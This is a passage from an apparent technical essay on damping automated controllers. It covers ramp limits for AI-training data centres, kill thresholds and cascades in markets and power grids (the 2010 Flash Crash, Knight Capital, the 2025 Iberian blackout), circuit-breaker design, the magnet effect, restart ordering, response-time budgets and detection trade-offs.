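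An owner can avoid the added lag by setting the rate limit above the fastest change needed to damp the largest expected swing. If the equipment cannot move that fast, the controller should issue smaller commands. Klyde tested this in a Learjet, with a system that pushes back on the pilot's stick and scales down the command when the control surface falls behind. An automated controller could likewise correct a smaller fraction of the error while its output is at the limit.

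Another remedy is to make the output reverse direction as soon as the demand does, instead of waiting until the output meets the demand. This removes most of the lag but leaves an offset that the controller must correct later. Engineers working on the Gripen's problem designed a limiter that uses feedback to compensate for the lag.

The ARPANET's half-hop limit also delayed its responses, but the ceiling of 90 kept the resulting swings small. An aircraft has no comparable ceiling on how far its nose may pitch.

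### Ramp limits for AI training

Grid operators have begun to apply rate limits, which they call ramp limits, to data centres that train AI models. Thousands of processors calculate in lockstep, and their power use drops almost to idle when they pause to exchange results. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) estimate in *EasyRider* that a job on 50,000 processors might draw 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 while communicating. These swings can happen within milliseconds, whereas a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 megawatts a minute.

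Random timing helps little because each processor needs the others' results before it can continue. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA found that the power swings in one large job were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. Long transmission lines and neighbouring generators can resonate in that range, so even modest swings can build up.

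Alberta's grid is small, with an average demand of about 10.2 gigawatts, and has few connections to its neighbours. In guidance issued in June, its operator, AESO (2026), warned that data centres connected to the transmission system may have to ramp no faster than 10 megawatts a minute, up or down. At that rate, a 450-megawatt site would take 45 minutes to reach full power from zero. Large wind and solar farms in the province already had to be able to limit their upward ramps, but no such mechanism existed for customers' loads.

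AESO derived the figure from the reserves that balance the whole grid, but the limit applies to each site separately. Five sites ramping together could add 50 megawatts a minute. As with the download programs, a limit that is safe for one controller may be unsafe for several. AESO also wants sites to notify its control room and submit a plan before they ramp up or down, which would allow it to stagger their ramps.

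Limits set as a share of rated power are easier to combine. Jensen and colleagues and *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) both point out that if every rack of computers changes by at most 10% of its rated power a second, the whole site also changes by at most 10% of its rated power a second. Engineers can then design one rack without knowing how many others there will be. But the allowed change in megawatts still grows with the size of the site. At 10% a second, a 150-megawatt site could ramp at 900 megawatts a minute, 90 times what Alberta may allow.

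The size of the battery depends largely on how strict the limit is. If a load jumps by D and the grid's supply may rise only at a rate R, the battery must fill the difference for a time D/R, supplying D²/(2R) of energy. A 150-megawatt jump needs 0.2 megawatt-hours of storage at 10% a second and almost 19 at 10 megawatts a minute. Doubling the jump quadruples the storage needed, so starting a large job in stages allows a much smaller battery.

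Operators can also smooth the load without storage by running useless work that consumes power. Choukse and colleagues built software that runs extra matrix multiplications whenever processor activity drops, which slows training by less than 5%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that the cluster's operator eliminated the power pulses from training with a similar smoother.

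NVIDIA's GB200 processors have the same function built in. The operator sets how fast power may rise and fall, a minimum level to hold during pauses, and how long to hold it after work stops. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, setting the minimum at 90% of rated power raised energy use by 10.5%. For a job averaging 100 megawatts, that would add about 92 gigawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $9 million at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

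Even then, the load can vary by at least 20% of rated power, because brief peaks reach 110%. A utility that allowed a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts would need an additional measure.

Burning power makes more sense at the end of a job than during pauses, which occur every few seconds. If a 100-megawatt load stops and the site ramps down at 10 megawatts a minute, the same formula gives a waste of 8.3 megawatt-hours, worth about $830. That is cheap if it happens once a week. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend processor controls for starting and stopping, and storage in each rack for the repeated swings.

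NVIDIA's later GB300 system caps power at the start of a job, burns power at the end and uses capacitors for short swings in between. The capacitors hold 65 joules per processor, enough to cover a one-kilowatt swing for 65 milliseconds. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* reports that the capacitors cut peak demand by 30% in a training test.

Estimates of how long the built-in smoothing lasts differ somewhat. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with the usual five years for a processor, but they want evidence from real use. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts it at one to two years, depending on use, and presents the company's own software as an alternative. A site that relies on the built-in smoothing to meet a legal limit should plan for when it wears out.

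Batteries can cover longer swings. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that kept its ramps within 10% of rated power per second. On the same two-processor server, it used 19% less energy than burning power did. Much of that saving came from avoiding the warm-up period that burning power needed, so the 19% figure probably overstates the benefit for a job that runs for weeks. The prototype cost about $3,500, and the team used an ageing model to estimate that its battery would last 10 to 60 years, depending on how deep the swings are.

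A battery also needs a second, slower controller. Small losses and measurement errors gradually fill or empty it, and a full battery cannot absorb a sudden drop in load. The prototype checks the charge every five seconds and nudges it back towards half.

Liang (2026), in *Inference as Flexibility*, tried to make the battery smaller by adjusting inference, the work of answering users' requests, on the same site. In a simulated 150-megawatt data centre under Alberta's limit, a battery alone had to supply 29 megawatts at its peak when training started. Slowing inference as well cut that peak to 14 megawatts and the energy drawn from the battery by 71%. It also lowered inference throughput by 19%, which seems a large loss to accept unless batteries are scarce. Without a battery, slowing inference cut throughput by 29%, and the site still broke the upward limit for 90 seconds. Adjusting inference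 was less useful when training stopped, because the site would then have to speed inference up, and the processors can take on only so much extra work before users' answers slow down.

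## Setting the thresholds at which a controller pauses or shuts off

Step limits and output bounds keep a controller working within a safe range. Crossing a kill threshold takes it out of the loop, either for a fixed pause or until somebody restarts it. This stops any harm the controller is doing but also removes any benefit, so its owner should work out what it contributes during a disturbance before setting the threshold.

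### Causes and supports

A limit on losses would stop both a program that floods a market with mistaken orders and one that supports the market by buying when prices fall, because both lose money when prices move against them. Stopping the first program relieves the market, but stopping the second lets prices fall further.

On 6 May 2010, limits of this kind removed much of the buying support from the US stock market. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) gives an account from inside the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. At 2:32 pm, a large trader's program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Orders to buy the contract fell from about 100,000 that morning to 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 about four minutes later, and the price dropped 5%.

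Buyers of individual shares then withdrew too. Trading firms told the SEC that they had hit limits on positions, risk, losses or system capacity, or that they no longer trusted the prices they saw. Each limit protected the firm that set it, but together they left sellers with almost nobody to sell to. Shares in Procter & Gamble went from a 23% loss to a 36% loss within about a minute, then rose more than 25% over the next five minutes.

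The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 followed a similar pattern. Voltage in southern Spain was high, and power plants have protective equipment that disconnects them when voltage passes a threshold. A running plant can help hold voltage down, and transmission lines raise voltage when they carry less power, so each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining plants. More than 2,000 megawatts of generation disconnected in about 20 seconds, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power seconds later. The expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, identified a cascade of excess voltage. The Spanish government's inquiry found that some plants appeared to have disconnected before voltage reached the level they were required to withstand.

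An owner can test which kind of controller they have by suspending it briefly in calm conditions and seeing whether the measured quantity moves towards the danger level or away from it. But the result may not hold in a crisis. Berman reports that high-frequency trading firms, taken together, turned from neutral to net sellers in the 15 minutes before 2:45, and that their activity dropped considerably afterwards.

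If a controller provides support, its owner can have it withdraw that support gradually instead of all at once. A firm with a loss limit of $10 million could halve its orders at $5 million and halve them again at $7.5 million. AWS's automation needed a similar restraint when it removed healthy capacity.

### When many controllers share one threshold

A shared threshold is most dangerous when each controller that leaves pushes the rest closer to it. Suppose there are n controllers, each departure moves the reading by k, and the owners have spread their thresholds evenly over a range R. Each departure then triggers, on average, a further

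nk/R

departures. This is the loop gain of the cascade, and the cascade dies out if it is below 1. If 40 plants each raise the voltage by half a kilovolt when they leave, the thresholds must span more than 20 kilovolts. If they span only 5, each departure triggers four more. With identical thresholds, the first departure takes everyone else with it.

If a grid does not have 20 kilovolts to spare, the plants have to stay connected through larger disturbances, or each must have less effect when it disconnects. Spreading the thresholds also makes some owners' plants disconnect earlier than others, so the owners are unlikely to arrange it among themselves.

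Disconnecting the source of a problem can also make things worse if too many controllers do it at once. German rules once required small solar inverters, which feed power from rooftop panels into the grid, to disconnect when frequency reached 50.2 hertz. Removing some generation is the right response to high frequency, but as solar power grew, the amount set to disconnect at 50.2 hertz came to far exceed any likely surplus. If a surplus of 500 megawatts pushed frequency to the threshold and 6,000 megawatts of inverters disconnected, the grid would be short 5,500 megawatts. The continental European grid holds only about 3,000 megawatts of fast reserve.

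The repair replaced the single shut-off threshold with a gradual reduction in output. Since 2012, new inverters have had to cut their output by 40% for each hertz above 50.2. In the example, the inverters would cancel the surplus at about 50.41 hertz while still supplying nearly 92% of their output. A German ordinance of 2012 also required changes to more than 300,000 existing installations. If an older inverter could not reduce its output gradually, technicians could set it to shut off at a different frequency from its neighbours, so that the group's combined output fell more gradually.

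Large customers can also disconnect from the grid at the same time. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data centres in northern Virginia switched to their own backup power within about 80 seconds. According to NERC's review, it began with a fault on one transmission line. Automatic equipment kept switching the line back on, so the fault produced six dips in voltage. Some data centres' power supplies counted the dips and transferred to backup after three in a minute. As with route flap damping, one failure was counted as many. Frequency and voltage rose, but the grid coped. Each data centre had set its protection without allowing for others on the line disconnecting too.

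### What to measure

A kill threshold is only as reliable as the measurement it uses, which must stay accurate during an emergency. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes despite having several limits and monitors. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains why none of them stopped the trading.

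Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician had installed new code on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, a setting meant for the new code activated a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function no longer registered when an order was complete, so the router kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and left Knight with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions.

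Knight's router sent out millions of orders after receiving only 212. Knight capped the price of an order relative to the market, but the cap did not apply to these orders. The mismatch between orders entering and leaving the router was the clearest sign of trouble, and Knight had no control that compared the two. Such a comparison is a good choice for most controllers because it doesn't require forecasting the market or the grid.

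The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit. At that morning's average rate of almost $150 million a minute, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. But the limit was not linked to anything that could stop the router. Staff had to notice the breach on a monitor that did not display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

A reading can also be out of date without looking wrong. The US market-wide circuit breaker halts all share trading when the S&P 500 index falls far enough. On 24 August 2015, many shares were slow to open on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), and until they did, the index used their closing prices from the previous trading day. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the SEC staff's summary, reports that the index fell by only 5.2% while a large fund that tracks it fell by 7.8%.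 The breaker's first trigger was a 7% fall, so it did not halt trading. If every share in an index has fallen 8% but 35% of the index's weight is still at old prices, the index shows a fall of 5.2%.

The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) keeps the index despite the risk of stale prices, rather than switching to the price of the fund or the futures contract, because a temporary shortage of buyers can distort the price of any single product, as it did in May 2010. The system that watches the index can read three separate data feeds, which protects against a broken feed but not against stale prices, since all three carry the same index.

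Independent measurements would reduce both false alarms and missed faults. Suppose each of three sensors gives a false alarm on 1% of occasions and misses 5% of real faults, and their errors are unrelated. A rule that stops the controller when at least two report a fault gives a false alarm on about 0.03% of occasions and misses 0.7% of faults. If all three sensors draw on the same source, most of this advantage disappears.

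Some thresholds trigger a pause based on the predicted size of a reaction, before it happens. The E-mini's exchange, CME, used a function called stop logic to prevent chains of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. According to CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the function paused trading when the latest price would have set off a chain of these orders that moved the price by more than 6 points. CME could predict this because it held the waiting orders. An owner who cannot see what counterparts are about to do has to rely on what has already happened.

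### Where to set the trigger

A controller always stops some time after a fault passes the threshold, because the system has to measure the fault, decide to stop, send the command and deal with actions already under way. If the fault doubles every 10 seconds and stopping takes 30 seconds, it reaches eight times the threshold by the time the controller stops. In general, a fault with doubling time d grows by a factor of 2^(s/d) over a stop time s, so the threshold must be no higher than the largest tolerable fault divided by that factor.

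| Time needed to stop | Highest safe threshold, for a fault that doubles every 10 seconds |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 71% of the tolerable level |
| 10 seconds | 50% |
| 30 seconds | 12.5% |
| 60 seconds | 1.6% |

The threshold must be higher than ordinary fluctuations. If normal readings reach 20% of the tolerable level, a system that needs 30 seconds to stop has no workable threshold, because any threshold low enough to be safe would also stop the system during normal operation. The owner would have to cut the stop time to less than about 23 seconds or slow the fault down, for example with a rate limit.

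Stopping often takes longer than the design suggests because people carry out some of the steps. In March 2020, the US market-wide circuit breaker halted shares four times. Each time, CME stopped the related futures manually about a minute late, after hearing of the halt on a conference call. Roughly 4,400 contracts traded during those delays, according to the MWCB Working Group. Options exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

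Knight's losses were so large mostly because it took so long to stop the router. Had losses built up evenly, each minute would have cost about $10 million. Staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading, and one attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made them fail in the same way as the eighth. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A firm can take its time repairing a disconnected router, so the rule should be to stop first and diagnose afterwards.

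Fixed thresholds also go out of date. The United States introduced its market-wide breaker in 1988, after a one-day fall of 22.6% in the Dow Jones index, and set the triggers in index points. The percentages in brackets show how large a fall the points represented when each rule began.

| Rules | First trigger and halt | Second trigger and halt | Third trigger and halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (12%), 1 hour | 400 points (19%), 2 hours | None |
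| 1997 | 350 points (5.4%), 30 minutes | 550 points (8.5%), 1 hour | None |
| April 1998 | 10%, up to 1 hour | 20%, up to 2 hours or the rest of the day | 30%, rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 20%, rest of the day |

As share prices rose, a 350-point fall in the Dow became a smaller percentage drop. A fall of that size first halted the market on 27 October 1997, when it amounted to 4.54%, a drop the Dow had matched on 11 earlier days since 1945. SEC staff found little sign that the market had been short of buyers. Trading resumed after half an hour, and 24 minutes later prices reached the second trigger, which closed the market for the day. The exchanges then switched to percentages and much wider triggers. These proved too wide in May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% without reaching the 10% trigger.

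The current 7% trigger is a compromise between those two failures. The S&P 500 fell that far within a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021, so the breaker rarely interrupts ordinary trading.

### The magnet effect

A threshold can change the quantity it is applied to, because people who expect a halt may act before it comes. In a market, for example, traders who fear being unable to sell may sell early, which brings the halt closer. This is called the magnet effect.

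*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows how it can arise without panic or mistakes. The paper models two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. The optimists borrow to buy more shares. In an open market, the share price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. If optimists value the share at $100, pessimists value it at $90 and the optimists own 80% of the wealth, the price is about $98.

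Under a rule that closes the market once the price has fallen by a set percentage, an investor with borrowed money could not sell if bad news arrived after the closure, and might be unable to repay. The optimists must therefore repay their debts by the time the market closes. The pessimists have to be willing to buy what the optimists sell, so the closing price reflects the pessimists' opinion alone, however little of the wealth they own. In the example, the price has to lose about $8 on the way to the threshold. The optimists expect this and sell earlier, which lowers the price and makes it more volatile.

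The effect is larger when pessimists are few. If they own only a tenth of the wealth, the open-market price is $99 and has to fall by $9. A market full of confident, indebted buyers may therefore have the greatest need for a wide threshold, even though it seems to need one least.

In the model, the magnet effect is how much a breaker raises the probability that the price reaches the threshold in a given time. The effect is negligible when the price is far from the threshold and generally grows as the price approaches, then shrinks once the price is so close that it is almost certain to reach the threshold with or without the breaker. A designer who relies on records from before the breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often it will halt trading, and may set the threshold too tight.

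In the model, a tight breaker still makes very large daily price ranges less likely, but it makes moderate ranges more likely and raises typical volatility. The modelled halt is also severe, because the market stays shut until the end of the trading period, when investors learn the share's true value. A 15-minute halt should frighten investors less. The 2017 version also starts with a market that works perfectly, so there is no problem for a halt to fix. The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), finds that breakers can raise or lower investors' overall welfare, depending on whether people trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally.

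On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 share index moved 5% and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%. The index reached both thresholds that day, the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it had fallen 5% by 9:42 am. After the halt, it reached 7% in about two minutes, and the market closed at 9:59. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that night. Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* quotes the regulator's statement blaming a "magnet effect" for speeding up the declines.

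Prices might have dropped 7% on both dates anyway, because China had just let its currency fall sharply and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Even so, the design repeated the American mistakes of 1997. In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), analysts said the triggers were too low and too close together. After the first halt, traders knew that another 2% drop would lock them in until the next day. In the present US rules, the first two triggers are 6 percentage points apart, and the second leads only to another 15-minute pause. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price changes in response to new information.

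The American evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues measured how far the E-mini was from the next circuit-breaker threshold between 2013 and 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility and trading volume rose as the distance shrank, and that volatility rose faster near the threshold. The model predicts this, but falling markets are often volatile for other reasons, and the E-mini data contain no parallel market without a breaker for comparison.

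The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March 2020, the index fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching 7%. On the four days when it triggered a halt, it later fell to between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close. Those four days are reasonable evidence against a magnet effect at 13%, especially 16 March, when the index came within a percentage point of that trigger.

It is weaker evidence about the first. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second, because bad news had built up overnight, so traders had no time to watch the market approach the threshold. Only the halt on 18 March followed a gradual fall. The group also included the exchanges that run the breaker, and it drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger, which closes the market for the day and most closely matches the model.

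Limits on single stocks may work differently. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite of a magnet effect for China's daily price limits. These limits let trading continue within the permitted range, so traders have less to fear from them than from a market closure.

The mechanism can affect any controller whose shutdown hurts its users. If customers learn that a service cuts everyone off at 90% load, they have an incentive to rush their requests in at 85%. A designer can weaken that incentive by keeping the halt short, promising a definite restart and setting the next trigger far away. Hui Chen also advises setting the threshold in proportion to normal volatility and looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working. He saw no obvious signs of that in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the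 halts.

### A pause or a full stop

A pause is suitable when a controller works properly but conditions are abnormal. A five-second pause was enough for the E-mini market on 6 May 2010. A pause does not fix a broken controller, so Knight's router would have resumed its unwanted trading after any pause.

At 2:45:28 that afternoon, CME's stop logic paused the contract, stopping both buyers and sellers. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to rise, even though the original selling program was still running. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45 and continued until 2:51. The pause therefore worked without removing the seller.

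The timing suggests that the pause caused the recovery, but a single case cannot prove it. CME Group, which has an interest in the matter, points out that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause while the stock market, which had no such function, kept falling. The stock market had only partial pauses. NYSE slowed trading in individual shares when their prices moved sharply, while other exchanges continued as normal. Some people argued that this sent orders to places with even fewer buyers, and others argued that it gave buyers time to arrive. The trading firms Berman interviewed said that NYSE's pauses worried them but had not stopped them from trading. He concluded that firms' own pauses did harm because they began at different times.

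The pause must last longer than whatever is causing the disturbance. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a market in which mistaken orders and stop-loss sales arrive during a fixed period. That period keeps running while the market is shut, so fewer of these orders arrive after it reopens and the price moves less. If the orders waited for the reopening, as retries do when a server is down, the halt would only postpone them.

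Current rules use both pauses and full stops. In the United States, individual shares trade within bands around their recent average price. If quotes stay at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. A separate SEC rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits. This rule already applied to Knight in 2012, so the problem was the firm's compliance rather than the rule's wording.

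European Union rules require every exchange to be able to halt or restrict trading when prices move sharply, but let each exchange set its own price thresholds. An exchange can therefore fit its thresholds to the volatility of the shares traded on it, although different exchanges can then halt at different moments. The rules also require a firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill function that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

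### Who restarts, and in what order

A fixed pause can end automatically because it is designed on the assumption that the controller is sound. After a full stop, a person should restart the controller, and only once someone has found the fault. The restart also needs its own threshold, set by the hysteresis rule, or the controller will soon stop again. The US market-wide breaker instead avoids repeated halts by limiting its 7% and 13% triggers to one use each per day.

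The bands for individual shares have no such limit. On 24 August 2015, they triggered 1,278 pauses. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like a company's. Those 327 averaged more than three pauses each, while 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

Part of the trouble was that many of the shares inside the funds had not yet started trading, so traders could not easily tell what a fund was worth. But a fund that tracks Nasdaq's largest companies also swung violently, even though all Nasdaq shares had opened on time. SEC economists found that a fund's size, usual trading volume, volatility and usual supply of orders did not predict whether it would pause, so an owner could not have used these figures to identify the vulnerable funds beforehand.

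Several exchanges now make the restart depend on price as well as elapsed time. They hold an auction to set a reopening price, and if the result falls outside a permitted range, they extend the auction instead of opening. The MWCB Working Group found that in March 2020, funds on exchanges with this rule were less likely to pause again within 5 or 30 minutes than funds on Nasdaq, which did not yet have it. Differences between the funds themselves may explain some of the gap. Nasdaq has since adopted the rule.

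Controllers that supply information or support to others should restart first. After the March 2020 halts, CME agreed to reopen stock index futures 10 minutes into a 15-minute halt, so that traders can see five minutes of futures prices before shares reopen. Each share reopens first on its home exchange, then on the others. All S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each March 2020 halt. They reopened fastest on 18 March, when all of them had been trading before the halt and the industry had practised three times.

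Restarts are still likely to be volatile. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares trading around the four halts and finds that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening. Trading volume also rose, particularly purchases of the shares that had fallen most. The working group and WFE, the exchanges' trade body, both judged the halts effective. Unless the owner allows for the initial burst of activity after a restart, it may trip the threshold again.

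Loads on a grid have to return in steps. The Virginia data centres stayed on backup power until their operators reconnected them by hand, which prevented a sudden return of 1,500 megawatts. If operators had reconnected them 100 megawatts at a time, five minutes apart, the last group would have returned 70 minutes after the first. Random delays can also spread out the return without a coordinator, but an operator who can see the grid's spare capacity can stop the sequence if that capacity runs short. Generators should return alongside the loads, since either one returning alone would upset the balance between supply and demand.

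An unrehearsed shutdown may take longer than designed. The working group recommended that important trading firms take part in at least one test of the market-wide breaker each year, including the restart. According to the SEC's 2022 document on NYSE's rule, the exchange itself must join every industry-wide test and help prepare a report after any real halt. Owners of other controllers can also run tests to time a full stop, and use the longest result when they set the threshold.

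## Combining the limits and measuring what they cost in speed

Most of the limits described so far slow a controller, and the delays add up when an owner combines several. A response-time budget lists every delay between a real change and the controller's full response, so the owner can compare the total with the time available.

### Adding up the delays

Suppose demand for a service suddenly doubles. Its autoscaler averages incoming requests over five minutes and responds once the average is 10% above normal. It waits a random time of up to a minute, then adds 10% more servers every five minutes until capacity matches demand. New servers take two minutes to start.

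The average passes the 10% mark after 30 seconds, when a tenth of the five-minute window contains doubled demand. Seven steps of 10% multiply capacity by 1.1⁷ = 1.95 and eight multiply it by 1.1⁸ = 2.14, so doubling takes eight steps. That means 35 minutes from the first step to the last, or 40 if the controller has just acted and must sit out a full cooldown first. The other delays add a few minutes:

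| Stage | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Average leaves the dead band | 0.5 min | 0.5 min |
| Rest of an earlier cooldown | 0 | 4.5 min |
| Random delay | 0 | 1 min |
| Seven more steps, five minutes apart | 35 min | 35 min |
| Last new servers start | 2 min | 2 min |
| Total | 37.5 min | 43 min |

Delays that run at the same time count only once, so the table lists the cooldown as 4.5 minutes instead of five. The steps take up most of the total time, so a shorter averaging window would barely shorten it. Steps of 20% would double capacity in four steps and cut 20 minutes. In general, growing by a factor G in steps of a fraction c takes ln G / ln(1 + c) steps, rounded up.

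The dead band and the averaging add more delay when demand rises gradually. If demand doubles every 20 minutes, it takes 2.8 minutes to rise by 10%, and a five-minute average lags demand by about 2.5 minutes.

### How long the reserves last

Raising capacity by 10% every five minutes doubles it about every 36 minutes, so demand that keeps growing faster than that will eventually exceed capacity. Google Cloud asks heavy users of its storage service to double their request rate no faster than every 20 minutes. If demand doubled every 20 minutes, servers that started at 70% load would be full after about 25 minutes, even if the controller took its first step at once.

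If demand suddenly doubles from 70% to 140% of the original capacity, it uses up the reserve immediately and overloads the service until the fourth step takes effect, 17.5 to 23 minutes later. The shortfall adds up to between 3.8 and 6 minutes of the original servers' full output. The service must either queue that much work or reject 15% to 19% of requests during the overload.

Some bursts are too short for any autoscaler to respond to, so only capacity that is already running can absorb them. *FluidPD* (2026) describes one in a replay of requests to AI models, in which the amount of incoming text rose by almost half within seconds. New workers took a median of 111 seconds to become ready after the decision to add them, and never less than 100.

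Standing reserves are expensive. *Cap-and-Track* (2026) reports that one AI service needed 25 processors for its average demand over three months and 99 for its busiest hour. Even a large reserve may fall short. In one record of AI requests examined in *TokenScale* (2025), about a quarter of requests exceeded the throughput of a system with three times the usual provision. Averages are also a poor guide to the reserve needed. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) cites measurements in which the burstiness of requests changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next, and reports that predictions based on the average rate underestimate waiting times, especially near full load.

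An owner who relies on somebody else's reserve should check its terms. According to AWS's *DynamoDB on-demand capacity mode*, the database can immediately serve up to twice its previous peak, but it may reject requests if demand exceeds that level within 30 minutes. DynamoDB customers who buy a fixed capacity get a smaller reserve for bursts. In *How does Amazon DynamoDB handle spiky loads in short intervals?*, AWS advises them not to rely on it, because the database may use it for maintenance without notice.

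### Two measures to report together

To judge damping, an owner needs to know how many needless actions it avoids and how long the controller takes to respond to a real change. Neither figure is enough alone, since a controller could avoid every needless action by never acting, or avoid delay by acting on every reading. Suppose that, on a recorded day, an undamped autoscaler makes 30 needless changes and responds to real surges in two minutes. If the damped version makes two needless changes and responds in nine minutes, damping has avoided 28 needless changes but added seven minutes to each response. Route flap damping and the Texas dead band both involved a trade-off of this kind.

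The owner can count needless actions by checking the record for actions that later readings did not justify. Measurements of response time should include the slowest cases as well as the average, because the controller cannot respond to a surge that arrives just after an action until the cooldown ends.

Measures of average shortage can hide the difference between controllers that change capacity rarely and those that change it often. *Ready for Rain?* (2016), from the research group of the benchmarking organisation SPEC, shows two platforms that adapt very differently but have the same average shortage and spend the same share of time short of capacity. It adds a measure that counts superfluous or skipped adaptations and is negative for a sluggish platform. A platform can score zero and still adapt badly if it makes the right number of changes at the wrong times. *A Trace-Based Performance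 Study of Autoscaling Workloads of Workflows in Datacenters* (2017) also divides each shortage by the demand at that moment, since being five servers short matters more when a service needs ten than when it needs 500.

### False alarms against detection delay

Statisticians have worked out how far one of these measures can improve without harming the other. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with noisy readings whose average shifts by a tenth of their standard deviation at the 500th reading. The shift is too small to see by eye, but a method called CUSUM can detect it by adding up evidence across readings. For each reading, CUSUM calculates how many times likelier that reading would be after the change than before it, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total that can't drop below zero. With an alarm threshold of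 2, CUSUM caught the shift 60 readings after it happened. A threshold of 1 would have caught it sooner, but would also have given a false alarm at reading 112.

If false alarms may come no more often than once in γ readings on average, the average delay in the worst case is at least about

ln γ / D

readings. D is the average evidence that each reading supplies once the change has happened. For normally distributed readings with standard deviation σ and a shift of δ, it equals δ²/(2σ²). *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the bound as a matter of saving up: a detector must collect ln γ units of evidence before it can stop, and it receives D units per reading. CUSUM comes close to this limit when false alarms are rare. The formula assumes independent readings and a known size of shift, so real systems usually do worse.

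Suppose an autoscaler reads the load every 15 seconds, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points and the true load rises by 5 points. Then D is 0.5. Allowing one false alarm a day, or one in 5,760 readings, means a delay of at least 17 readings, or 4.3 minutes. Allowing only one a week raises the minimum delay to 5.3 minutes. No threshold can get below these minimums, and changing the threshold only trades false alarms against delay. Less noisy readings can reduce both. Halving the noise would cut the minimum delay at one false alarm a day to about 65 seconds.

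A dead band that checks each reading separately ignores the evidence from earlier ones. Accumulating that evidence lets a controller detect a small, lasting change without responding to every spike. The controller still needs a dead band wide enough to cover the effect of its own actions.

### Bode's sensitivity integral

In 1945, Hendrik Bode showed that a feedback controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another.

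The sensitivity S at a given frequency is the size of a disturbance with feedback divided by its size without. Below 1, feedback helps, and above 1 it does harm. If L describes how the loop changes a signal's size and timing at each frequency, S = 1/(1 + L). Lecture notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university, state the rule as

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × Σ Re(pₖ)

where ω is frequency, j marks a pure oscillation and the pₖ are the unstable poles of L. The real part of an unstable pole, Re(pₖ), is the rate at which a disturbance would grow if somebody cut the loop open. With no such poles, the right-hand side is zero, and the suppression and amplification cancel exactly on a logarithmic scale. With unstable poles, amplification must outweigh suppression.

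The rule has three conditions. The loop must be linear, so that doubling a disturbance doubles the response, and its behaviour must not change over time. The closed loop must be stable. L must be a ratio of polynomials with at least two more poles than zeros, so its response to very fast signals falls at least as quickly as the inverse square of their frequency. Chen notes in *Principles of Feedback Design* that the trade-off is easier with only one more pole than zeros.

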